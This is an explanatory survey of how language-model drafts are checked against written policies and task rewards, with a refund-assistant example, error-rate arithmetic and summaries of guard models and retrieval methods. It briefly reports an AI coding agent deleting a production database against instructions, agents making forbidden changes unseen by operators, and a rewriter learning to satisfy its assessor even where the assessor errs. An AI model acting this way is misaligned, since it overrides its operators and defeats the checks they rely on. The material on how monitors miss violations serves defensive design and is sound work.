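# Checking, revising and refusing language model outputs before release under written policies and task rewards

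## How a draft is checked before it is released

Operators increasingly use language models to take actions such as issuing refunds, cancelling bookings and changing databases. A system can check a model's output before a person reads it or a computer acts on it. A draft is an answer or proposed action that the system has not yet released. A checker is any component that judges a draft (the literature also uses "verifier", "guardrail" and "guard model"). It can be a second language model, a small trained classifier or a few lines of ordinary code.

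Some checkers compare the draft with a policy, the written rules an operator sets for what the system may output and do. Others estimate a task reward, a score for how well the draft does the job. Reinforcement-learning researchers, however, use "policy" to mean a model's learned behaviour, and security engineers use it to mean formal access rules. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, blames these different meanings for a good deal of confusion between the communities that build such systems.

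### One refund, from request to lesson

Take an invented example. A shop runs a refund assistant, a language model that answers customers and can make payments through the shop's software. Its policy has four clauses, a clause being one rule with its conditions and exceptions:

1. The shop refunds goods within 30 days of purchase.
2. For faulty goods the period is 12 months.
3. A refund over $200 needs a person's approval.
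4. The money goes back only to the original payment method.

A customer writes that the kettle she bought ten weeks ago no longer heats, and she wants her $60 back. The system first retrieves the relevant policy clauses. This step can fail before any checking starts. If the search finds the 30-day clause but misses the one on faulty goods, the system will wrongly refuse her a refund.

The model then drafts a polite message and a call to the payment software that would send $60 to the new debit card she mentioned. The checker compares the call with the clauses. Ten weeks is within the 12-month limit and $60 is under the $200 limit, but the draft fails because she paid with a different card.

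The next step depends on the verdict and the clause. In a release, the customer receives the message and the payment goes through. In a revision, the model gets the draft back with the reason it failed and writes a new one, which the checker judges again. In a refusal, the system withholds the answer or action and tells the customer so. In a hand-over, a person or a stronger, more expensive checker makes the decision. The kettle case needs only one revision, because the second draft names the old card. If the kettle had cost $260, the case would have gone to a member of staff however good the draft was. The right answer would have been a refusal if the kettle had worked perfectly, because ten weeks would then have been too late.

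Published systems follow much the same order but differ in when they stop revising. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a flagged answer using the clauses it seems to break, and refuses after a fixed number of attempts. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) allows five corrections, then returns "No solution". One of its checks is nearly the same as the shop's fourth clause. It compares the target of a refund with the source of the payment before the refund call runs. The check comes from the retail rules of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy.

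Most of the checks in *interwhen* run alongside the model's reasoning and interrupt it only on a violation, but a call that writes to a database must be checked before it runs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, show what can happen without such a check. They ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, as an airline agent in τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed change, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the transcripts afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

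An approval covers one text judged against one set of facts, so it may no longer hold if either changes before release. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested how their own publishing system handles such changes. The system stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved answer, and it blocked all 35 answers whose text they had altered after approval. When they altered only the record of the evidence behind an answer, the system still released the answer under its old approval in all 65 cases.

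After the decision, the system can store an outcome record containing the request, the clauses, the draft, the verdict and anything learned later, such as a complaint or a reversal by staff. It can use one or more records to derive a lesson, a reusable statement that it retrieves for later requests. The shop's lesson might be to look up the clause on faulty goods when a customer says a product has stopped working, even if the customer doesn't use the word "faulty". *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds lessons of this kind from mistakes that users report, without changing the underlying guardrail model. Lessons can be wrong, overlap or go out of date, so the system also needs consolidation, which means merging, narrowing, weighting and deleting lessons as evidence accumulates.

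The systems of 2026 that check and revise drafts combine older components. One is the content filter. Bei and colleagues name Llama Guard (2023), a trained model that sorts prompts and answers into safe and unsafe, and NeMo Guardrails (2023), a toolkit for writing rules and workflows around a model. Another is the answer verifier from mathematics and planning, which picks the best of several complete solutions (best-of-N selection). Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from 2023, had models revise their own output after criticism and keep written notes on failed attempts. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that a chance to revise does not by itself establish that an action satisfies a company's rules. By 2025, several groups were compiling such rules into checks that run before the action. OpenAI also published models that year that label content under whatever policy a developer supplies,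 described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

### Why operators train and check

All of this happens at inference time, while the model handles a request, and the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. An operator could instead train the model until it follows the rules unaided. Pasting the policy into the prompt takes the least work, but then nothing checks whether the model follows it.

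Putting a policy in the prompt is useful as guidance, but it does not enforce the policy. Baracaldo calls relying on it "Pretty Please" enforcement and gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that an agent with the policy in its prompt commits fewer violations but still makes substantial errors. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of 200 real security incidents, policy text in the prompt made gpt-5.2 more compliant on actions that need approval and claude-sonnet-4-6 less compliant.

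Training a model on a checker's verdicts can reduce how often it violates a policy. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) did this with a gate, a checker in code that blocks forbidden tool calls. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Yu then trained the model to prefer runs that completed the task without a violation over runs in which the gate would have blocked a call. On tasks held out from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the gate was also switched on, the share of runs in which it blocked a call fell from 39.2% to 8.8%.

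So the gate fired much less often after training, but it still fired in about one run in eleven. Training also lowered the completion rate on the travel tasks from 33.3% to 16.7%, partly because the model had stopped creating calendar events at all, including those the user needed. These results come from a single author at a company, on small models, and the figures with the gate on come from one training run. A stronger model might well start from a lower rate of violations. Reddy and colleagues tried gpt-5.2, and their gates still fired in 43 of 250 runs, though some of those blocks may have been mistaken.

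Fine-tuning can raise compliance, but even a very low violation rate is an average over many requests and doesn't guarantee compliance on any one of them. Bhat and colleagues give this as their reason for checking at inference time, since a guarantee for each input requires a check on that input. The guarantee covers only the rules that the checker encodes, and it fails if the system gives the checker a wrong fact, such as the wrong card number.

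The other reason for a separate check is that rules change faster than models. If the shop cuts its 30 days to 14 for a sale, somebody edits one line and the check applies the new rule to the next request. Retraining takes data, time and another round of tests, and Kim and colleagues consider it often impractical for the sparse corrections that users send in. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents it as a feature that operators supply the policy with the request instead of training it into the weights. A separate check also helps when the operator replaces the model but keeps the rules. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) argues for writing requirements down once and verifying them at runtime for every model.

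### Allowed and right

A policy check establishes whether the rules allow a draft. A task-reward check estimates whether the draft is right, using tests, a trained scoring model or the observed result. The two checks can disagree. Suppose a customer is owed $60 for a kettle, and one draft drops a zero and refunds $6 to her original card. That draft follows every clause of the policy but leaves her $54 short. Another draft refunds the full $60 to her new card. The amount is correct and she is happy, but the draft breaks the fourth clause because the money didn't go to the original card.

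Both kinds of disagreement are common in tests of agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 165 tasks on business software that carry explicit prohibitions. On average, the models obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of these tasks and fully succeeded in 66.8%. Since success requires obeying the prohibitions, in roughly 24% of cases an agent did nothing forbidden and still failed, as with the $6 refund. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows the reverse. Claude Opus 4.8, working through the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of tasks but met every item on the checklist of constraints in only 19.0%. At least 24.6% of tasks therefore ended in a working result that violated some constraint. Stronger agents tended to do better on both measures, but this trend doesn't show whether a particular draft is acceptable.

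How often a successful run hides a violation depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Yu cites a result from the companion paper *NOMOS* (2026), on compiling written policies into gates, in which 17 of 98 successful runs broke a clause. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) puts the share at 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, reported for three models. It uses a much broader definition, which also includes misstating a rule, inventing a price or ignoring what the customer asked for. Its judge was a language model, GPT-5, although the team analysed 131 cases by hand. The *NOMOS* figure is firmer because it rests on explicit rules about actions, but it misses violations in what the agent said.

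Sometimes nearly every run that passes the task check also complies with the policy. In one batch of airline runs with a gate in place, Yu found a violation in just 1 of 152 successes. That benchmark scores success by comparing the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change usually fails the task too. An operator whose task check is that strict gains little by also running a policy check on the successes. Few real tasks come with an expected result to compare against, and an operator who runs only one of the checks should know which failures it will miss.

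### Counting the errors

A bad draft may be defined as one that breaks a policy clause, one that gets the task wrong, or one that does either. Under any of these definitions, a checker that accepts or rejects drafts can make two kinds of error: a false release, where it accepts a bad draft, and a false block, where it rejects a good one. Yu's gate produced some possible false blocks when it objected to calls in 71 successful training runs. In 26 of those runs, the call was the action the user had requested.

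Three numbers describe the situation. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, f the rate at which the checker accepts bad drafts, and t the rate at which it accepts good ones. Coverage c, the share of all drafts that the system releases, is

c = b·f + (1 − b)·t

and released risk, the share of released drafts that are bad, is

released risk = b·f / c

Alpay and Alpay use the same two formulas. Say that 10% of the refund assistant's drafts are bad, and that the checker accepts 10% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. For every 1,000 drafts:

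| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 855 | 45 (false blocks) | 900 |
| Bad drafts | 10 (false releases) | 90 | 100 |
| All drafts | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The checker releases 865 of 1,000 drafts, so coverage is 86.5%. Ten of the released drafts are bad, which makes the released risk about 1.2%, down from 10% without a checker. The checker passes 95% of good drafts, but a third of the drafts it rejects (45 of 135) are good.

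The proportion of blocks that are false depends on b, the share of drafts that are bad. If the model improves until only 1% of its drafts are bad and the checker stays the same, released risk drops to about 0.1%, but about 85% of blocks are false. An operator who trains the model and keeps the old gate should expect something like this, and may need to loosen or repair individual checks. Averages over a whole set of checks can hide which ones are faulty. When Reddy and colleagues audited their four airline gates separately, one gate had been right in all 161 of its blocks and another in only 5% of its blocks.

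The formulas describe a single pass. If the system sends all 135 rejected drafts back for revision, and half of the new versions are still bad, the same checker will release about 64 more good drafts and about 7 more bad ones. Coverage rises to roughly 94% and released risk to 1.8%.

A checker therefore lowers the risk only if f is smaller than t. Coverage is a weighted average of the two, so when they are equal, the checker in effect discards drafts at random, and the released drafts are as likely to be bad as the discarded ones. Alpay and Alpay found a case close to this in their own product. They used 900 answers, 302 of which human annotators had marked as containing at least one claim that the source text did not support. The production checker, which ran on a 14-billion-parameter model, made a structured assessment of each answer's role, sources and coverage of the request. It accepted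 291 of the 302 bad answers and 95.2% of the good ones. The released risk was 33.8%, compared with 33.6% for publishing everything.

They then gave the same model a much simpler instruction, to judge only whether the evidence supported every factual claim. It accepted 41 of the 302, and released risk fell to 9.3%. But it also accepted only 66.9% of the good answers, so coverage fell to about 49%. A shop using this check would have to send about half of its drafts to staff or back to the model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong refund is than a late one.

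## Finding the policy clauses that apply to a request

The error rates in the refund example assume the checker has the right clauses. If it has the wrong clauses, or only some of the right ones, it can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. An operator can supply the whole policy with every request or let the system search for the clauses that apply.

### The whole policy or a selection

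The refund shop should put all four of its policy clauses in the prompt. They fit in a few lines, no search can miss one, and the exception for faulty goods always appears next to the 30-day rule it modifies. Longer policies can also be included whole. τ²-bench, for example, puts the full airline, retail or telecom policy into the agent's instructions, according to *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving such material from the prompt into a model's weights.

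A large company may have hundreds of documents, though, and the system would have to process all of them for every draft and every revision. With a long list, the result can also depend on the order of the policies. Bei and colleagues had a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model score a list of policies against unsafe answers, then shuffled the list. In 28.3% of cases, a different policy scored highest after the shuffle. Scoring each policy separately cut this to 5.5%. Order would probably affect a larger model less, but an operator who pastes in a long policy can easily check by repeating the shuffle.

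The operator also can't assume that the model's training covered the rules. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a case study in customer support, notes that a company's routing rules and version-specific policies are unlikely to appear much in general models' training data.

Agents complete fewer tasks when they have to search for the rules themselves. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a relative of τ²-bench, the agent works for an invented bank and has to find the bank's rules in a knowledge base. According to the summary in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the best agent that had to search (GPT-5.2) completed 25.52% of tasks at the first attempt, while the best agent given the right documents (Claude 4.5 Opus) completed 39.69%. Because these are different models, the 14-point gap is only a rough measure of the effect of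 searching. Finding the rules was also only part of the difficulty, since the best agent still failed six tasks in ten when it had the right documents.

Many operators will want to keep some policy text in the prompt and retrieve the rest when needed. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) always has its service instructions and core rules in the prompt, along with an index that briefly describes each document in the knowledge base. It searches for and reads the full documents only when it needs them. A bigger version of the refund shop could do the same, always keeping the clauses on staff approval and the original payment method in the prompt because they apply to every refund and missing one would be expensive.

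### Methods of retrieval

The simplest search compares the text of the request with the text of each clause. A keyword search ranks clauses by the words they share with the request. An embedding search uses a model that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It then returns the clauses whose vectors are closest to the request's. In the kettle example, "no longer heats" shares no words with a clause about faulty goods, so a keyword search would probably miss the clause, while an embedding search has a fair chance of finding it.

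Neither helps much with the clause on refunds over $200, because whether it applies depends on an amount, and a request for $60 looks about as similar to the clause as a request for $260. In other cases, it helps to search with the draft as well as the request. For instance, a customer may never mention a card, but the drafted payment call must include one. It also helps to store more than the rule's own words. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, converts policy files into records that hold definitions and a statement of scope alongside the rule, so a search could match a request against the scope.

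Some systems retrieve past cases instead of rules. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a content filter at Meta around a library of example prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe, with a short explanation. For each new prompt, the system finds the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model classifies the prompt using those four for comparison. An operator can change the filter's behaviour within minutes or hours by adding examples, without retraining. On a dataset unlike its training data, the filter's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.229, where 1 is perfect. This rose to 0.791 after the team added 1,691 examples to the library from that dataset and one other.

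The filter follows unsafe examples far more readily than safe ones. When Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library, the filter's verdict flipped on 99.49% of the safe prompts but only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute this to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. An operator can therefore make such a filter stricter by adding examples, but may struggle to relax one that blocks too much.

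Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025), in *RAR*, do without the classifier. They add marked documents describing harmful requests to the collection the system already searches. If a user's request retrieves enough marked documents, or one of them ranks high enough, the system rejects the request before the model writes a draft. The method blocked 88.8% of the unsafe questions in a test set, compared with 69.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals. It also blocked about 26% of the safe questions, whereas Claude refused about 7%. They had generated marked documents for all 98 of the benchmark's subtopics, so the test questions always had something to match. A real operator's collection would have gaps, and they acknowledge that the method's performance depends on how good its documents are.

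Past cases and planted documents can show that a request resembles something bad, but to apply a rule and its exceptions, a checker needs the rule's text. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a 4-billion-parameter model the record of an agent's actions and the titles and scopes of the policies in a library. The model selects up to five policies, a tool returns their full clauses, and the model judges the actions against them. In sample code that FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, publishes for the model, an agent emails a database password to an outside address. The library has one policy on external messaging and one on calendar colours, and fetching the messaging policy returns a clause against sending credentials to external recipients.

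Jiang and colleagues shuffled and renumbered the policy list for every training case and added invented decoys, to stop the model from memorising positions or numbers. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of cases in which the model fetched the right policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Part of that gain may have come from fetching more policies, since the average number fetched rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and a case counts as a success if the right policy is anywhere among them. Fetching more is a reasonable trade, because an extra policy adds only some reading time and the model picked decoys less than 1% of the time.

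The selection step also slightly improved the verdicts, as measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases that the checker catches. Across six benchmarks, the full model averaged 88.15 out of 100, compared with 85.83 for a version trained without policy selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.17, but it judged the records without any policies. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 10 policies to 50, selection accuracy fell from roughly 99.4% to 97.1%, while average F1 rose from 86.1 to 87.9. Nobody has shown how well the method works with thousands of policies.

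### PolicyMem: policies as subspaces

PolicyMem, published by Bei and colleagues in September 2026, replaces the text search with a geometric method. A language model turns each policy's description into a vector. A small trained network converts that vector into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space, and a standard procedure makes them mutually perpendicular and one unit long. Together they span a subspace, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane through the origin. The subspace is "low-rank" because it has only eight dimensions, while the full space has 256. Using several directions allows the subspace to represent different ways an answer can break the same policy.

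The same language model encodes the user's question and the draft answer together as a vector z of length 1. The score of policy p, its projection energy, is

e_p = ‖U_pᵀ z‖²

where the columns of the matrix U_p are the policy's eight directions. The formula projects z onto the subspace and squares the length of the projection. The result is 1 if z lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if z is perpendicular to it.

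For example, suppose an answer has the three-dimensional vector z = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). A policy whose subspace is the plane of the first two axes gets a score of 4/9 + 4/9, or about 0.89. One whose subspace is the plane of the last two axes gets 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. The scores need not add up to 1, so an answer that breaks several policies can score high on all of them.

PolicyMem reduces the scores to seven numbers, including the highest, the second highest and the average. The language model uses these numbers to give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", without access to the question, the answer or the policies. Each score depends only on the case and one policy, so the order of the policies doesn't affect the scores or the verdict. Adding a policy can change the verdict but not the existing scores.

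Bei and colleagues tested PolicyMem on five benchmarks of harmful content. Using a 3-billion-parameter model trained separately on each benchmark's training data, it averaged an F1 of 0.924 on safe answers and 0.887 on unsafe ones. WildGuard, the existing guard model with the best averages, scored 0.900 and 0.863. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyMem because WildGuard was used as released, without separate training for each benchmark. WildGuard was still slightly better at detecting unsafe answers on WildGuardMix, which its developers made (0.753 against 0.744).

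Ranking the policies by score also shows which ones an answer violates, a task called attribution. PolicyMem reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.863, where 1 would mean that the violated policies always ranked above all the others. Qwen3-8B, a prompted general model, reached 0.587.

To add a policy, an operator supplies its description and the system computes a new subspace. Bei and colleagues tried this with the 20 policies of the Aegis 2.0 benchmark. With no labelled examples, detection reached 92% of the level of a system trained on all the policies together, but attribution reached an mAP of only 0.271. Fifty labelled examples per policy raised attribution to 93% of the jointly trained level. Without those examples, the system will catch most bad answers but often attribute them to the wrong policy.

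PolicyMem uses the highest-scoring policies to guide its rewriting. A separately trained model, the rewriter, receives their text along with the question and the flagged answer. The assessor, which does the scoring and judging, then checks the new version. If it rejects that version, the policies that still score highest guide any further attempt before the system refuses. The assessor accepted 99.1% of flagged answers after one rewrite and at least 99.9% within three.

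Those acceptance rates are weak evidence of safety, because the same assessor had selected the rewriter's training data. It chose the candidate rewrites it rated safest as examples to imitate, and later supplied pairs of accepted and rejected rewrites for preference training. A rewriter trained this way learns to satisfy the assessor even where the assessor is wrong. Two outside models, o3 and GPT-5.2, served as more independent judges. They rated the safety of single rewrites at 3.98 out of 4 on average, but only 76.8% of the rewrites were also informative and helpful enough to pass. The pass rate for Qwen3-8B on the same test was 69.3%.

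Bei and colleagues also propose using the highest score, max e_p, as a sign of whether any policy covers a case. A random unsafe answer outscored a random safe one about 96% of the time. But the figure was still 93% when they trained the system without one benchmark and removed that benchmark's policies. Some of this is probably because the benchmarks' policies overlap. Most such benchmarks have a category for violence, for example. Either way, an operator can't infer from a high score that the library contains the right policy.

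A policy may apply even if it gets a low score. In training, safe answers count as matching no policy, so a careful answer about medicines should score low on the policy that governs it. In the shop, a correct refund for a broken kettle would score low on the clause that permits it. PolicyMem's policies are 77 categories of harm, which are simpler than a shop's policies, and the benchmarks don't test time limits, amounts or exceptions.

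### What a missed clause costs

The harm depends on which clause the search misses. If it misses the clause on faulty goods, the system wrongly refuses the request even though the check itself is correct, as in the kettle example. If it misses the clause on staff approval, a $260 refund goes out without it. In both cases the log contains a real clause and a valid argument, so a reviewer who reads only the log will find no error.

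Retrieval therefore sets a ceiling on enforcement. Let R be the share of bad drafts for which the search finds the clause that the draft breaks, and f the rate at which the checker accepts bad drafts when it has that clause. If the checker accepts every bad draft whose clause is missing, its overall rate of accepting bad drafts is

f′ = 1 − R(1 − f)

In the earlier example, f was 10% and the released risk was about 1.2%. With R at 90%, f′ is 19% and the released risk rises to about 2.2%. Perfecting the checker without changing the search would lower f′ to 10%, and so would fixing the search so that the original checker receives every clause.

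The search is less likely to find everything it needs when a request depends on several clauses. A refund for a $260 kettle that failed after ten weeks needs the clauses on faulty goods, staff approval and the payment method. If the search finds each clause 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The misses may not be independent. The figure could be as high as 90% if they all fall on the same requests, and it is 70% if no request has more than one miss. If the misses are independent, the search must find each clause 98.3% of the time to find all three 95% of the time.

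The easiest remedy is to retrieve clauses in groups. Jiang and colleagues group clauses by the operation they govern, such as sending external messages, and their 30 policies contain 358 clauses, about twelve each. If the shop files its four clauses under "refunds", the system can retrieve all four for any draft that contains a refund call, including both the rule and its exception. The multiplication then applies only to requests that involve several groups.

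### Conflicts, old versions and gaps

Even with every clause present, the checker has to determine which one prevails. The shop's 30-day and 12-month clauses contradict each other unless the specific one overrides the general one. Staff apply this rule without thinking, but a system needs the order of precedence in writing. The bank's instructions in *τ-Knowledge* state that their general guidance on transfers gives way to any guidance for a specific scenario in the knowledge base. The general guidance is always in the prompt, but the agent has to search for the override. If it misses the override, it will follow a rule that looks complete. Storing a link from each rule to its exceptions, so that fetching the rule also fetches the exceptions, would remove that risk.

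Some conflicts between policy documents cannot be resolved from the documents alone. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI developer has to write the operating policy for a retailer's support agent from case transcripts, emails, website captures and slide decks. A few of these sources disagree, and only the simulated client knows which version is current. The client also knows a few rules that appear in none of the sources, so the developer has to ask about both. Jiang and colleagues leave conflicting, overlapping and outdated rules to future work because their method assumes a library that contains a suitable policy with a clear scope.

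Outdated versions are especially hard for similarity searches, because a clause that allows 14 days reads almost exactly like one that allows 30. For PolicyMem, Bei and colleagues prove that the scores of two policies can never differ by more than the sine of the largest angle between their subspaces. If two versions of a clause produce nearly the same subspace, as their similar wording suggests they would, they get nearly the same score on every case.

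Agents that read the documents don't reliably notice which version of a clause applies. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on the records of a generated company. When only dates and small marks in the data showed which record the company relied on, agents gave one correct answer in 72 runs across two questions. They did better at finding a rule that somebody had stated outright on a call. An operator should give every clause a start date and an end date, and have ordinary code remove the versions that don't apply before the search begins. The operator should also keep the old text, because it may still apply to earlier purchases. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 June, a kettle bought in May may still fall under the old clause, so the filter needs the date of purchase as well as today's date.

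When the search finds no relevant clause, it may have missed one, or the policy may contain none for the case. If the system assumes that no clause applies and releases the draft, it never checks the draft against any clause the search missed. If it refuses instead, customers can't get help with cases the policy's writers didn't anticipate.

Older models, at least, are not good at noticing when the retrieved text does not contain the answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer in such cases. Even in the best setup, GPT-4o-mini declined only 42.66% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 33%. Newer models may do better, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

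It is safer to write the default into the policy, and the shop could do this with a clause that sends any payment no other clause permits to a member of staff. The system can also record why it stopped. *Semantic Geometry for Policy-Constrained Interpretation* (Phadke, 2025) proposes a loan-approval system with separate refusals for contradictory evidence and for evidence that cannot be interpreted in any way the policy allows. The paper's test is thin (it claims 100,000 loans, but its results table covers 200), but recording separate reasons is useful whatever the method. If the shop also logs "no clause found" as its own reason, staff can review those cases to see whether the search missed a clause and needs repair, or whether someone needs to write a new clause.

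## Checking a draft with a judging model

After the search finds the clauses, the system has to compare the draft with them. Many systems use a judging model for this, which is either a language model or a trained classifier. A judging model can apply rules that are hard to write as code, such as a ban on promising customers something the shop can't deliver.

A judging model may read the request, the draft, the policy clauses and the evidence. In the kettle case, the evidence is the order record, which shows the date of purchase, the price and the card the customer used. Without that record, the judge can't detect that the new debit card is the wrong one, even if it interprets the clause correctly.

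The output can be a label, a score, a written reason or some combination. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter judge from the French company Mistral, returns only a score. Its input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, one yes/no question, and the content to judge. As Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain, the score comes from the raw values z that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

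s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If the two values are 2 and 0, s is about 0.88, which counts as a yes because the default cut-off is 0.5. An operator can raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms but more missed violations, or lower it for the opposite effect. Mistral describes the score as calibrated, which would mean that about 88% of cases scoring 0.88 are violations. An operator should test whether that holds for its own drafts.

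OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before they give a label. The reasoning helps a person review the verdict and helps a model revise the draft, but it can be wrong even when the label is right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the operator's policy.

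### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Early guard models such as Llama Guard (2023) sorted content into harm categories learned in training, and many later ones, including Llama Guard 4 (2025), still do. The main objection, from Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), is that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. A model with fixed categories gives it the same label in both places, and changing the categories means retraining.

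Other models take the operator's policy as input along with the content. Google's ShieldGemma did this in 2024. OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025, and in August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a much smaller model that answers in a single word.

To make Shieldstral's answers depend on the exact category it was asked about, Calvi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmless texts so that each violated a chosen category but not a closely related one. For each rewritten text, they then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" when asked about the first category and "no" when asked about the second. A model that had only learned to recognise harmful text would answer "yes" to both.

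This training increased the number of violations the model caught. On a validation set with categories unlike those in training, a version trained only on public data caught 46.0% of violations, and 90.8% of its alarms were correct. Adding the rewritten texts raised the share of violations caught to 95.0% but lowered the share of correct alarms to 75.9%. Blending the weights of several versions gave a better balance, with 85.7% of violations caught and 92.0% of alarms correct.

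On the final test, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, slightly below the 94.1% of gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and is about seven times as large. However, Mistral designed the test, and language models wrote its texts. All its categories are also types of harm, such as identity theft, so the result gives little evidence of how either model would apply a rule like a 30-day return period.

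OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a judging model that reads a written policy. A large platform with a stable rule may have that many examples, but a shop that changes its return period for a sale won't have them for the new rule.

### One call or several

The system can give the judge all the relevant clauses in one call or make a separate call for each clause. A single call uses less compute, but the judge then has to apply several rules without confusing them. OpenAI tested single calls containing several of its own moderation policies and counted a case as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy in the call. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct in 46.3% of cases and gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model, in 43.2%.

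These figures understate the accuracy on each policy, because a single wrong label fails the whole case. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per call. If there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and with ten, about 93%. OpenAI also published no results for the same cases with one policy per call, so the test doesn't show how much combining policies reduces accuracy.

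In the documentation for its model *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral recommends asking one question per policy when the operator needs to know which policy a text violates. For a single overall verdict, it suggests listing the categories in the instruction and asking whether the content is unsafe. Mistral gives this advice without a measured comparison.

When the judge gives a separate verdict on each clause, false alarms add up. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of good drafts on each clause, the errors are independent, and one flag blocks the draft. With the shop's four clauses, 81% of good drafts get through (0.95⁴). With twelve clauses, the average size of a policy in Jiang and colleagues' library, only 54% do. To let 95% of good drafts through with twelve clauses, the judge can wrongly flag only about 0.4% of them on each clause. Fewer good drafts are blocked if the false alarms tend to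 fall on the same drafts.

The same arithmetic applies when one call returns a verdict for each clause. In *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, the model analyses the input once, then writes separate reasoning and a verdict for each policy. It is told not to let one verdict influence another. That instruction may help, but an operator should still shuffle the policies and check whether the verdicts change, as Bei and colleagues did.

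*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing documents such as confidentiality agreements, turns each rule into a logical formula and asks the language model only the small questions needed to evaluate it. For the shop, it might ask whether the product is faulty and whether the refund goes to the original card. A program then combines the answers into a verdict. This takes more preparation, but a reviewer who disagrees with the verdict can see which answer caused it.

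### What the judge is asked

The wording of the question put to a judging model can matter more than the model's size. The clearest evidence is the comparison by Alpay and Alpay described earlier. The checker in their own product, Lightcap, let through nearly all the bad answers, while a simpler instruction stopped most of them. The comparison used 150 tasks, with six answers each, from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers with human annotations. A third of the tasks were question answering, a third were summarising, and a third were turning structured data into prose.

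Lightcap's checker uses a broad questionnaire in which factual support is one of several items, while the simpler instruction amounts to a single question about factual support. Alpay and Alpay ran the questionnaire on three sizes of Mistral's Ministral model and the single question on the largest.

| Check | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Released risk |
|---|---|---|---|
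| Questionnaire, 3B | 301 of 302 | 98.3% | 33.9% |
| Questionnaire, 8B | 297 of 302 | 96.5% | 34.0% |
| Questionnaire, 14B | 291 of 302 | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Single question, 14B | 41 of 302 | 66.9% | 9.3% |

Increasing the judging model from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters blocked only ten more bad answers. Changing the question it was asked blocked another 250, but also blocked about 169 good ones.

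When given the questionnaire, the judging model accepted good and bad answers at nearly the same rate. The single question made it better at distinguishing them, not just stricter, though it still rejected a third of the good answers.

The result doesn't show which change made the difference. The single question drops most of the criteria, asks for one true-or-false value instead of a structured form, and tells the model to treat the evidence and the answer as data. It also reduces the output from 62 tokens (word fragments) per answer to about 8. Alpay and Alpay say their comparison measures the combined effect of the interface and the criteria. The labels also cover only factual support, so the questionnaire gets no credit for rejecting an accurate but incomplete answer.

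An operator can separate these effects by testing one change at a time on its own labelled drafts. Labelling the drafts takes most of the effort. The model calls are cheap, and Alpay and Alpay's main experiment and its pilots cost less than $2 at public prices. Until the operator has run these tests, it seems sensible to ask about factual support in its own question and, if completeness matters, to check that separately.

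The single question worked much better on some tasks than others. With it, the judge kept 81.1% of the good summaries but only 47.0% of the good answers written from structured data. About 62% of all the structured-data answers were bad, so the released risk was still 26.0% even though the judge rejected nine in ten of the bad ones. In question answering, where about 17% of answers were bad, the released risk was 4.8%.

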